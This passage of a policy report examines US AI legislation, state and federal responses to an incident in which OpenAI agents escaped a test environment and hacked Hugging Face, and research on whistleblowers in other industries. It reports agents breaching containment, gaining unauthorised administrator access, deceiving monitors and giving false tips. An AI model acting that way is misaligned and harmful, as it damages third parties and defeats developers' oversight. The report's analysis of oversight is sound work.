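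The bill has other weaknesses. As introduced, it would stop states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, although BillTrack50 notes that states would keep authority over consumer protection. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises another objection. Without staff able to assess a model, the Secretary would have to choose between trusting the company and issuing an order he could not defend.

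Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order would limit the damage from an incident, but the bill would give officials no power to act on a danger that someone had only predicted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a federal agency to protect the public.

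### The Senate in September 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, senators from both parties discussed a more modest proposal that would let the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This "duty of care" would make some dangerous but lawful conduct a violation, as the EU's rules do. If a whistleblower showed that a company had ignored an obvious precaution, the company would have to explain why. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November election.

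On the same day, Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Warner's office told Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. That single objection blocked the request, just as one objection blocked Grassley's whistleblower bill that month.

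Cruz does not oppose all legislation on the subject. In November he said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He rejected a proposal for a new AI committee, which would take the subject away from his own committee and others. Republicans more broadly oppose new rules out of concern for innovation. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market.

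Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. But Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passed.

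Even if Congress passes no new laws, its committees will be able to subpoena documents from developers and publish what they find, and several incoming chairs have promised to investigate technology companies. If an employee took her warning to one of them, it might be read aloud to the chief executive at a hearing. But the committee could not fine the company or stop the test, and SB 53 might not protect her from retaliation for going to Congress.

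## What governments have done so far with warnings about AI developers

Between July 2024 and November 2026, whistleblowers, campaign groups and AI companies themselves all gave American officials reasons to look into an AI developer. The strongest response so far is the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after an incident that OpenAI itself had announced.

### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

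In July 2024, some weeks after OpenAI withdrew the exit terms that Vox had exposed, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's staff agreements in a letter obtained by The Washington Post. They accused OpenAI of requiring employees to get its permission before giving information to federal regulators and to give up any reward for doing so. They asked the SEC to investigate and to fine the company for each improper agreement. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

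This was a report of a violation that is fairly easy to check, because officials mostly need to read the agreement. An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from telling the agency about possible securities violations, and an agreement can break the rule even if the company never enforces that agreement. The rule also applies to private companies such as OpenAI. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy firm, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees waive whistleblower rewards. A year later the SEC fined seven listed companies more than $3 million in total over similar terms.

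By the end of 2025, about eighteen months after the complaint, the SEC had announced no case against OpenAI over the agreements. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential and closes many of them without an announcement, so it may have questioned the company, obtained changes or decided that the terms were lawful. An OpenAI employee deciding whether to send the SEC her own report would not be able to tell whether any of this had happened.

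Congress responded publicly. Senator Grassley, whose office had a copy of the letter, wrote to Altman about the agreements on 1 August 2024. In May 2025, ten months after the complaint, he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The complaint probably helped persuade him, although the exit agreements and the open letter of June 2024 had already given him much the same reasons to act.

### Complaints from outside groups

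Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, which was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published framework with its safety report on the model and concluded that OpenAI had left out safeguards against misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) that the framework required at that level.

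OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and read it as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project did not need an insider, since both documents were public. An insider could have helped with the harder question of whether OpenAI's managers had always read the framework that way or adopted that reading as the release date approached. Internal messages on this point could have mattered a great deal to a defence of good faith.

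On 6 May 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta received another outside warning. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked him to reopen the agreement that had allowed OpenAI to complete its for-profit restructuring the year before. The coalition cited evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, which it said revealed failures of governance at the company. The state did not have this evidence when it approved the deal.

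That agreement may give Bonta power over OpenAI that he lacks over other developers. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter item based on a Politico report, describes it as binding and says that in it OpenAI committed to security measures, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. If OpenAI broke one of these commitments, Bonta could presumably enforce the agreement even where SB 53 did not apply. An employee who knew that the committee had never reviewed a particular model could then report that as a breach of the agreement.

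### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

In July 2026, hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

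California decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report to the state, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. It is not clear which office took this view. The view is consistent in most respects with the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, since nobody was killed or injured and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion.

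The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An official could have argued that hundreds of agents attacking another company met that test. Bonta later wrote in the lawsuit that OpenAI had developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because a model can deceive its monitors without making a catastrophe materially more likely. But they leave developers and employees with little idea of what the definition covers.

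Under the state's interpretation, the reporting rule did not require OpenAI to tell OES about the attack. Hugging Face knew about the attack, so it was unlikely to stay completely secret. If the agents had attacked a victim that never noticed, an employee who wanted to reveal the attack would have had no missed deadline to report. She would have needed to report some other violation, such as a false statement about how OpenAI tests its models.

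Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Newsom. He told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it. Eight members of Congress from California had taken the unusual step of intervening against SB 1047 in 2024.

On 21 August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, also asked for a stronger law. According to Constantin, it was the first major developer to call for changes to the Act. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, by Chen (2026), quotes the company as wanting the Act to "be amended to expand safeguards". OpenAI proposed that the Act should cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and that developers should have to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

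The attack on Hugging Face would meet this definition, and the word "could" might extend it to near misses, which SB 53 mostly leaves out. But the definition depends on harm to a third party, so it might not cover a break-in to the developer's own systems. The state alleges that a swarm of OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. An event like that could be a better warning of a serious loss of control than a small theft of somebody else's data. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger cybersecurity protections to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

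If the Legislature adopted the proposal and required companies to report such incidents, hiding one would become a violation that any employee could report. The staff who handle these incidents would become covered employees only if the Legislature also changed the whistleblower part of the Act. OpenAI published its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, leaving lawmakers little time to act in 2026.

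### Letters, investigations and subpoenas

The states used consumer protection and other general statutes instead of waiting for a new law. The first response came two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | 14 |
| 21 August | Alabama announces an investigation and a subpoena | 31 |
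| By 6 September | California's formal investigation becomes public | 47 or fewer |
| About 30 September | California serves a subpoena | About 71 |
| 12 November | Date of a complaint by four non-profit groups against five developers | 114 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 118 |

The multistate coalition of attorneys general (2026) relied in its letter of 4 August on what Hugging Face and the press had already published. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, the attorneys general were alarmed that OpenAI had run the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records.

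The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe, and to protect employees from retaliation for reporting "unlawful or harmful conduct", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That phrase covers dangers as well as violations of the law, so they were asking OpenAI to promise more than most state laws require. But the letter gives employees no rights, and someone OpenAI fired for reporting a lawful danger could not sue on the basis of the coalition's request.

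Alabama moved from a request to a legal demand 17 days later. Its Attorney General, Steve Marshall, was investigating whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act or other consumer laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) went to OpenAI's general counsel in San Francisco. Alabama demanded documents from OpenAI before California had served a subpoena of its own, although Alabama has no law like SB 53 and no frontier developer.

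Bonta may have begun looking into the incident before the subpoena at the end of September. Shopifreaks quotes him as having been "engaged with this incident since the start", and his office could have questioned OpenAI informally in July. The subpoena was part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. The California Attorney General's Office invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward, as the New York Attorney General's office had done two weeks before.

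In the week before the subpoena, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Census Bureau and SEC websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company looked forward to giving Bonta's office information about the Hugging Face attack and the steps it had taken since.

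The state alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can give several briefings and still withhold detailed information about incidents.

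An insider could help with a dispute like this even if she knew nothing about the attack. With a subpoena, the state gets only the documents that it thinks to describe and that the company agrees to hand over. If an employee told Bonta's staff what OpenAI calls its incident log and who keeps it, the staff could request the log by name, and the company would find it harder to offer a blog post instead.

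Newsom signed an executive order to speed up the state's oversight of AI and called for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, CBS News reported. Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to Congress asking it to regulate large AI models and their developers. Bonta's office said the letter was prompted by recent safety incidents and by insiders' warnings that the pace of AI development was becoming more dangerous.

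### A late notice to Australia

In June 2026, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later and possibly more than fourteen. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that the data was not public.

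How much this counts against OpenAI depends on when it discovered the access. If it did so in early September, while reviewing old test records, it reported quickly and the failure was in its monitoring. If it did so in July, when the whole industry was looking for similar cases, it took weeks to tell a foreign government. SB 53 would probably not have required a report in either case, because unauthorised access to health statistics is far from a catastrophic risk. For incidents the law does cover, the 15-day deadline starts only at discovery, so a company that monitors its agents badly has longer to report.

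Somebody on the review team may have wanted to tell Australia sooner. SB 53 does not list foreign governments as recipients, so an employee who emailed the Australian authorities could not have relied on that part of the Act. She would have done better to tell Bonta's office, though it might not have passed the news on.

The portal now matters to the lawsuit. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Myrow reports that the state cites the Australian case in response.

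### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Myrow describes this as an industry-wide investigation that followed the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If Axios is right, something else prompted the investigation, possibly an employee's tip, an outside complaint or the FTC's own interest in the industry.

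Outside groups had been complaining to the FTC about OpenAI for years. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group in Washington, asked it to investigate the company in March 2023, and that July the Washington Post reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a long demand for documents about possible harm to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center made another complaint, *In re OpenAI*, dated 29 October 2024. It is unclear whether either complaint influenced the FTC's actions. Myrow notes that FTC investigations can take years, and the agency had announced no findings from the new one when California sued.

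### California's lawsuit

Bonta filed the state's lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state may name later.

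On its first page, the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state argues that OpenAI deceived its customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight that it did not provide, and that letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission was unlawful in itself. Under the nuisance claim, which does not depend on any promise, the state asks the court to find that the testing endangered a considerable number of people and that this danger outweighed the testing's social value.

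Bonta is therefore trying to use general law, through the nuisance claim, to act against a danger, a power California otherwise lacks. The agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, and he can argue from those events that OpenAI's next tests would be dangerous too. He would have had a much weaker case in June if he had only an employee's warning about a flaw in the test environment.

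California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could range from an agent opening a website it should not have to one attacking a hospital. The state says it has asked for a description of each case. Without those descriptions, it is clear that containment often failed, but not how much danger resulted.

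Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks the return of money gained through unfair competition and any profits from the alleged misconduct, though it may be hard to show what a company earned from an internal test.

The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53 by a large developer. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was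 $1,250 per violation, and the total was that high because the company had sent out so many deceptive communications.

Pusateri told the Associated Press by email that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had found. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand misaligned behaviour by its models. He listed detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He did not deny that the attack happened. The dispute is over whether OpenAI should have foreseen it and whether the company misled anyone about its precautions.

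Other developers had similar incidents, so it is fair to complain about whom the state chose to sue, but this is less useful as a defence. Testing dangerous models in environments that leak may be a nuisance even if the whole industry does it, although a judge might hesitate to call a precaution obvious if no company had taken it.

Four non-profit groups did accuse other companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before the state's lawsuit, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It cites news reports of other incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The groups ask only for court orders. Since 2004, the law has required private plaintiffs, unlike the state, to show that they lost money or property because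 of the unfair practice, which few of the people endangered by a leaking test environment could do.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the state's lawsuit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. Ho said that discovery, in which each side can obtain evidence from the other, could also produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow, who has covered many such cases, added that the public may not see that account if the parties settle before trial.

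The lawsuit had made little progress in court by late November. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has found that OpenAI broke the law, and the state's account of the attack remains unproven.

### Insiders' evidence in the lawsuits

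The complaint's introduction gives no sound reason to think that the state sued on an employee's evidence. The state's lawyers attribute the number of losses of control to OpenAI's own admission, and they rely on the company's account for the fact that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. If the state did act on an employee's evidence, the lawsuit could be the first clear case of a government doing so against an AI developer.

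The lawyers mention employees once in the introduction, where they quote current and former OpenAI staff who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This is a general warning about fast progress in AI. It does not cover the test environment or the weeks before the attack, and the lawyers do not present it as a report to the state.

Some of the other allegations sound like things an employee would know. The state claims that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. These claims could come from a whistleblower, from the reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published in August, or from the company's briefings to Bonta's office.

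On the day Bonta sued OpenAI, his office again asked anyone with relevant information to contact it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Asking at that stage suggests that the office still wanted more witnesses, though the request may have been routine.

If the allegation about earlier signs is true, somebody at OpenAI could have seen the danger weeks before Hugging Face did. There is no public evidence that anyone reported it to the state, so the case does not show how California would respond to a protected warning.

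Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI is a better example of a government using insiders' accounts in a case. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued the company and Altman in June 2026, mainly over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to children and other users. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Florida also alleges that OpenAI broke a 2023 promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on controlling AI smarter than humans. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state puts the true share at 1 to 2 per cent and draws on researchers who said the work ran on the oldest and weakest chips.

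Those researchers may have spoken to journalists instead of the state. The complaint about computing power was already public. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had been struggling to get enough. Florida sued two years later, by which time the team no longer existed. The state could use the promise of computing power as evidence of deception, but the lawsuit came too late to help the team get it.

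### Changes at OpenAI before the lawsuit

OpenAI changed some of its practices well before any state sued it, so the lawsuit cannot have caused those changes. By 1 October, the day after Bonta publicised his subpoena, Pusateri had already said that the company had strengthened its research safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings.

The letter from the fifteen states might have prompted OpenAI to tighten its test environments. It arrived in early August, before the company published most of its findings. But by then OpenAI was also dealing with an angry victim, worldwide press coverage and its own alarm at an attack it called a "warning shot". Those would have been strong reasons to act even if no official had written. A change ordered by the San Francisco court would be easier to credit to the government, particularly if it were a safeguard that OpenAI had declined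 to adopt.

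## What studies find about tips and enforcement in other industries

No AI case yet shows clearly what a protected report adds to a government's response. More is known about accounting fraud, false billing of the government and workplace safety, because agencies in those fields have received enough employee reports for researchers to compare hundreds or thousands of cases. Employees in those fields uncover a good deal of wrongdoing, and cases with a whistleblower tend to end in larger penalties. Researchers find it harder to establish how much of the difference the whistleblowers caused.

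### Who uncovers corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

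Employees revealed 17 per cent of those 152 frauds, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, revealed 14.5 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, and auditors about 10 per cent. The SEC, whose job includes finding such frauds, revealed 7 per cent.

The study probably understates the employees' share. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the disclosure, but an employee who secretly tipped off a reporter counted as the media. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

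Employees come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while the SEC has to look for it. People with inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to be the ones who revealed a fraud, though this effect disappeared in an analysis that gave more weight to the largest frauds.

One result casts doubt on whether laws such as SB 53 lead more employees to report problems. After Enron collapsed, Congress gave whistleblowers at listed companies new protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Act affected how often employees revealed frauds. Over the same period, the share of frauds revealed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 per cent, after a new standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The data end in 2004, so the Act had little time to work and there are few later cases. Still, requiring auditors to look for fraud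 seems to have changed behaviour faster than protecting employees who report it.

Half of the auditors who revealed a client's fraud lost that client in the same year or soon after, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors when someone else revealed the fraud. Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors from 2028, which gives those auditors a similar reason to keep quiet.

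The sample contains only frauds that became public and led to a serious lawsuit, so it cannot show how many frauds nobody caught or how many a company quietly corrected after an employee complained to a manager.

### Penalties and speed

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) studied whether enforcement cases end differently when a whistleblower is involved. They took the actions that the SEC and the Justice Department had brought since 2002 over false financial statements and looked for employees' allegations against the same companies. One source was 934 complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, which also handles retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

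Whistleblowers were involved in 22.5 per cent of the 658 actions, according to CFO, a publication for finance executives. The table gives the averages the researchers' model predicts after allowing for differences between the cases.

| | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the company, if there was one | $8.7 million | $30.7 million |
| Penalties for its employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
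| Prison sentence, if there was one | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

The researchers advise caution about these figures because a few very large cases can greatly change an average. Their estimates also changed considerably between versions. A draft described by the National Law Review put the extra penalty for companies at more than $90 million. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) put it at about $77 million. The difference in the table is $22 million. The earlier versions covered actions back to 1978, so the estimates are not strictly comparable, but the variation is still a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect.

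The 2018 article reports that agencies began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved, but they did not necessarily finish sooner. In the 2015 version, the total duration was about 10 months longer with a whistleblower, an increase of 10.9 per cent, which implies that an average case lasted more than seven years.

The type of whistleblower may explain part of this. CFO reports that the time to discovery tended to be shorter when someone tipped off the agency at the start, while proceedings tended to be longer when the whistleblower only helped with an investigation already open. The extra evidence may take time to work through, or agencies may look for inside help in cases that are already difficult.

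### The selection problem

Call and colleagues studied only tips that accompanied an enforcement action, so their comparison leaves out tips that officials read and discarded. This omission can make whistleblowers look useful even if they add nothing to a penalty.

Suppose that a large violation always brings a fine of $10 million and a small one $1 million, whether or not a whistleblower is involved. An agency receives 1,000 tips, 50 about large violations and 950 about small ones. It has few staff, so it pursues only the 50 large cases. The average fine in its whistleblower cases is therefore $10 million.

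The agency's inspectors also find 200 violations on their own and pursue all of them. The mix is the same as in the tips, so 10 are large and 190 are small. The fines total $290 million, an average of $1.45 million per violation.

No whistleblower raised any fine, and the agency did not pursue 95 per cent of the tips, yet the average fine is almost seven times higher in cases that involve a whistleblower. If the agency had pursued every tip, that average would have fallen to $1.45 million, the same as in cases without a whistleblower, even though the agency would have been doing far more with the reports.

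Comparing average fines can also understate what whistleblowers contribute, because it doesn't show whether the agency would have found the violations without tips. In the example, the agency might never have found the 50 large violations on its own, and those cases brought in $500 million.

Call and colleagues tried to address the problem by controlling for the seriousness of each case, using measures such as how widespread the violation was and how much harm it did. That helps, but officials may have chosen a tip because of something no database records, such as a damning email.

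OSHA's records contain an example of selection. *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints*, by Errico, Leonelli and Raghunandan, draws on more than 285,000 complaints that employees made to the agency between 2012 and 2019. Complaints from workplaces with a larger share of Black employees were less likely to lead to an inspection. When OSHA did inspect those workplaces, it found more severe problems and imposed higher penalties. Officials probably demanded stronger grounds before acting on these complaints. Someone who saw only the penalties might conclude that OSHA took these complaints more seriously than others.

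The disparity was greater in offices with fewer resources, where officials had to choose among complaints more often. Anonymity did not reduce it. An AI agency might not repeat this bias, but if it were understaffed, it would also have to judge quickly whom to believe, and it could not detect its mistakes by looking at its successful cases.

### Whether companies behave better afterwards

A report might also change a company's conduct without any penalty. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies that had faced a whistleblower's allegation with similar companies that had not. The companies that had faced an allegation became less likely to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the difference lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation.

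The sample was 317 large listed companies whose employees had complained to OSHA of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, according to Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*. Wilde's explanation is that managers learn from a complaint that someone has come forward and that the SEC may now watch them more closely. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the central question about AI, because the managers may have changed their behavior before any agency acted.

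Another possible explanation is that employees complain when a company's accounting is at its worst, and some improvement would probably follow anyway. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* points out that retaliation complaints cover only part of all whistleblowing. If a company listened to its employee and corrected its accounts, she would have no retaliation to report, and the company would not be in the sample.

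Auditors may add to the pressure on companies. Kuang, Lee and Qin found that companies paid higher audit fees when a whistleblower had made allegations about them to a regulator, whether or not the allegations had substance. Auditors seem to deal with some allegations while they are still internal, so the regulator's involvement may not explain the higher fees. Companies were less likely to have to correct their accounts later if their auditors put in more effort that year. An AI auditor in Illinois might also examine a developer whose employee had complained more closely, but only if the auditor learned of the complaint.

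### What rewards do

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Health care companies bill the government for much of their work, so their employees are more likely to qualify for this reward. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and how hierarchical the companies were.

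Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested the effect of money in a better way, using more than 5,000 lawsuits filed under the Act between 1994 and 2012. During those years, three appeals court decisions raised the sums that whistleblowers could expect in some parts of the country but not in others. The researchers compared the courts bound by each decision with the rest, before and after it, so they could largely separate the effect of the money from other changes.

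The affected courts received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5 per cent longer investigating the average lawsuit, and the shares of lawsuits that it joined and that settled each rose by about 3 per cent. A surge of worthless claims, which critics of rewards had predicted, should have lowered these last three figures. Employees also did not become less likely to report inside the company first.

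The researchers could see every lawsuit, including the failures, so they also avoided much of the selection problem. Their earlier paper, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), reported that only 30 per cent of the lawsuits settled. That figure is more sobering than comparisons of average penalties, especially since it describes people who were confident enough to go to court.

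The studies disagree about how badly whistleblowers suffer. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, only 17 employees had their names made public, and 82 per cent of them said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Dey and colleagues traced up to 1,168 whistleblowers and found that their long-term income was about $6,500 a year, or 8.6 per cent, lower than that of similar colleagues. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 20 years.

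The income figure may understate what whistleblowers lost. The researchers could not see people's pay, so they used the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who took a much lower-paid job but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing. The lawsuits describe a harsher experience, in which companies fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases and retaliated in some way in all but 21 per cent.

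These sums are small compared with what an employee of a frontier developer could lose. Kokotajlo expected to lose about $1.7 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, roughly 12 times the average expected reward. Rewards under the False Claims Act also come out of money the government recovers, so there would be no money to reward an employee whose warning prevented a dangerous test.

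### Doubt that anyone will act

Some insiders stay silent because they expect an agency to do nothing. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed them in 2010 and concluded that whether their agency would act on a report mattered more to them than fear of how it would treat them. But respondents may have overstated their public spirit, and they were thinking mainly of their own agencies, not of a regulator of private companies.

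Employees in private-sector surveys also express this doubt, though fear of retaliation tends to rank first. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) reports that about half of the nearly 4,000 employees Leonelli surveyed in 2023 thought regulators lacked the interest or ability to act against companies. The consultancy EY surveyed 5,464 managers, staff and board members in 53 countries in 2023 and 2024 and found that employees feared being ignored (Insurance Journal, 2024). Of those who had used a company's whistleblowing hotline, 54 per cent said they had felt pressure not to. EY sells companies advice on such matters, so it has some interest in finding that hotlines work badly.

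Heese and Leonelli also used more than a million tips to OSHA to measure what people did, whereas surveys record what people say they would do. OSHA's rule was to issue a press release about an employer's violation only if the penalty exceeded a set amount, so the researchers could compare places where OSHA had announced a penalty with places in the same state where it had punished a violation without announcing it. If doubt keeps workers silent, news of a penalty nearby should lead to more tips.

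Tips about other employers in the same industry and county rose by about 15 per cent after a press release. The increase was larger when the announced case had begun with a whistleblower, as one would expect if workers had doubted that OSHA acted on tips. But the increase came mainly from press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, so some workers may simply have learned that they could complain. The effect disappeared after about six months.

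The study shows that visible enforcement encourages reports, at least for a while. It seems reasonable to infer that visible inaction discourages them, but the evidence for this is indirect. No study described here followed employees whose reports an agency had ignored to see whether they or their colleagues reported again.

Heese and Leonelli also estimate that 554 press releases produced about 400 more tips, which led to 172 more inspections and the discovery of 845 more violations. OSHA fined the employers $1.89 million for these violations, or about $2,200 each.

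The claim that the press releases also prevented 144 injuries is less secure. The footnote explaining the calculation uses a 0.48 per cent fall in injuries, which would be between one and two injuries. Preventing 144 would require a 48 per cent fall, so either the percentage or the total must be wrong. Employers may also have improved safety because the press releases frightened them, not because their workers sent more tips.

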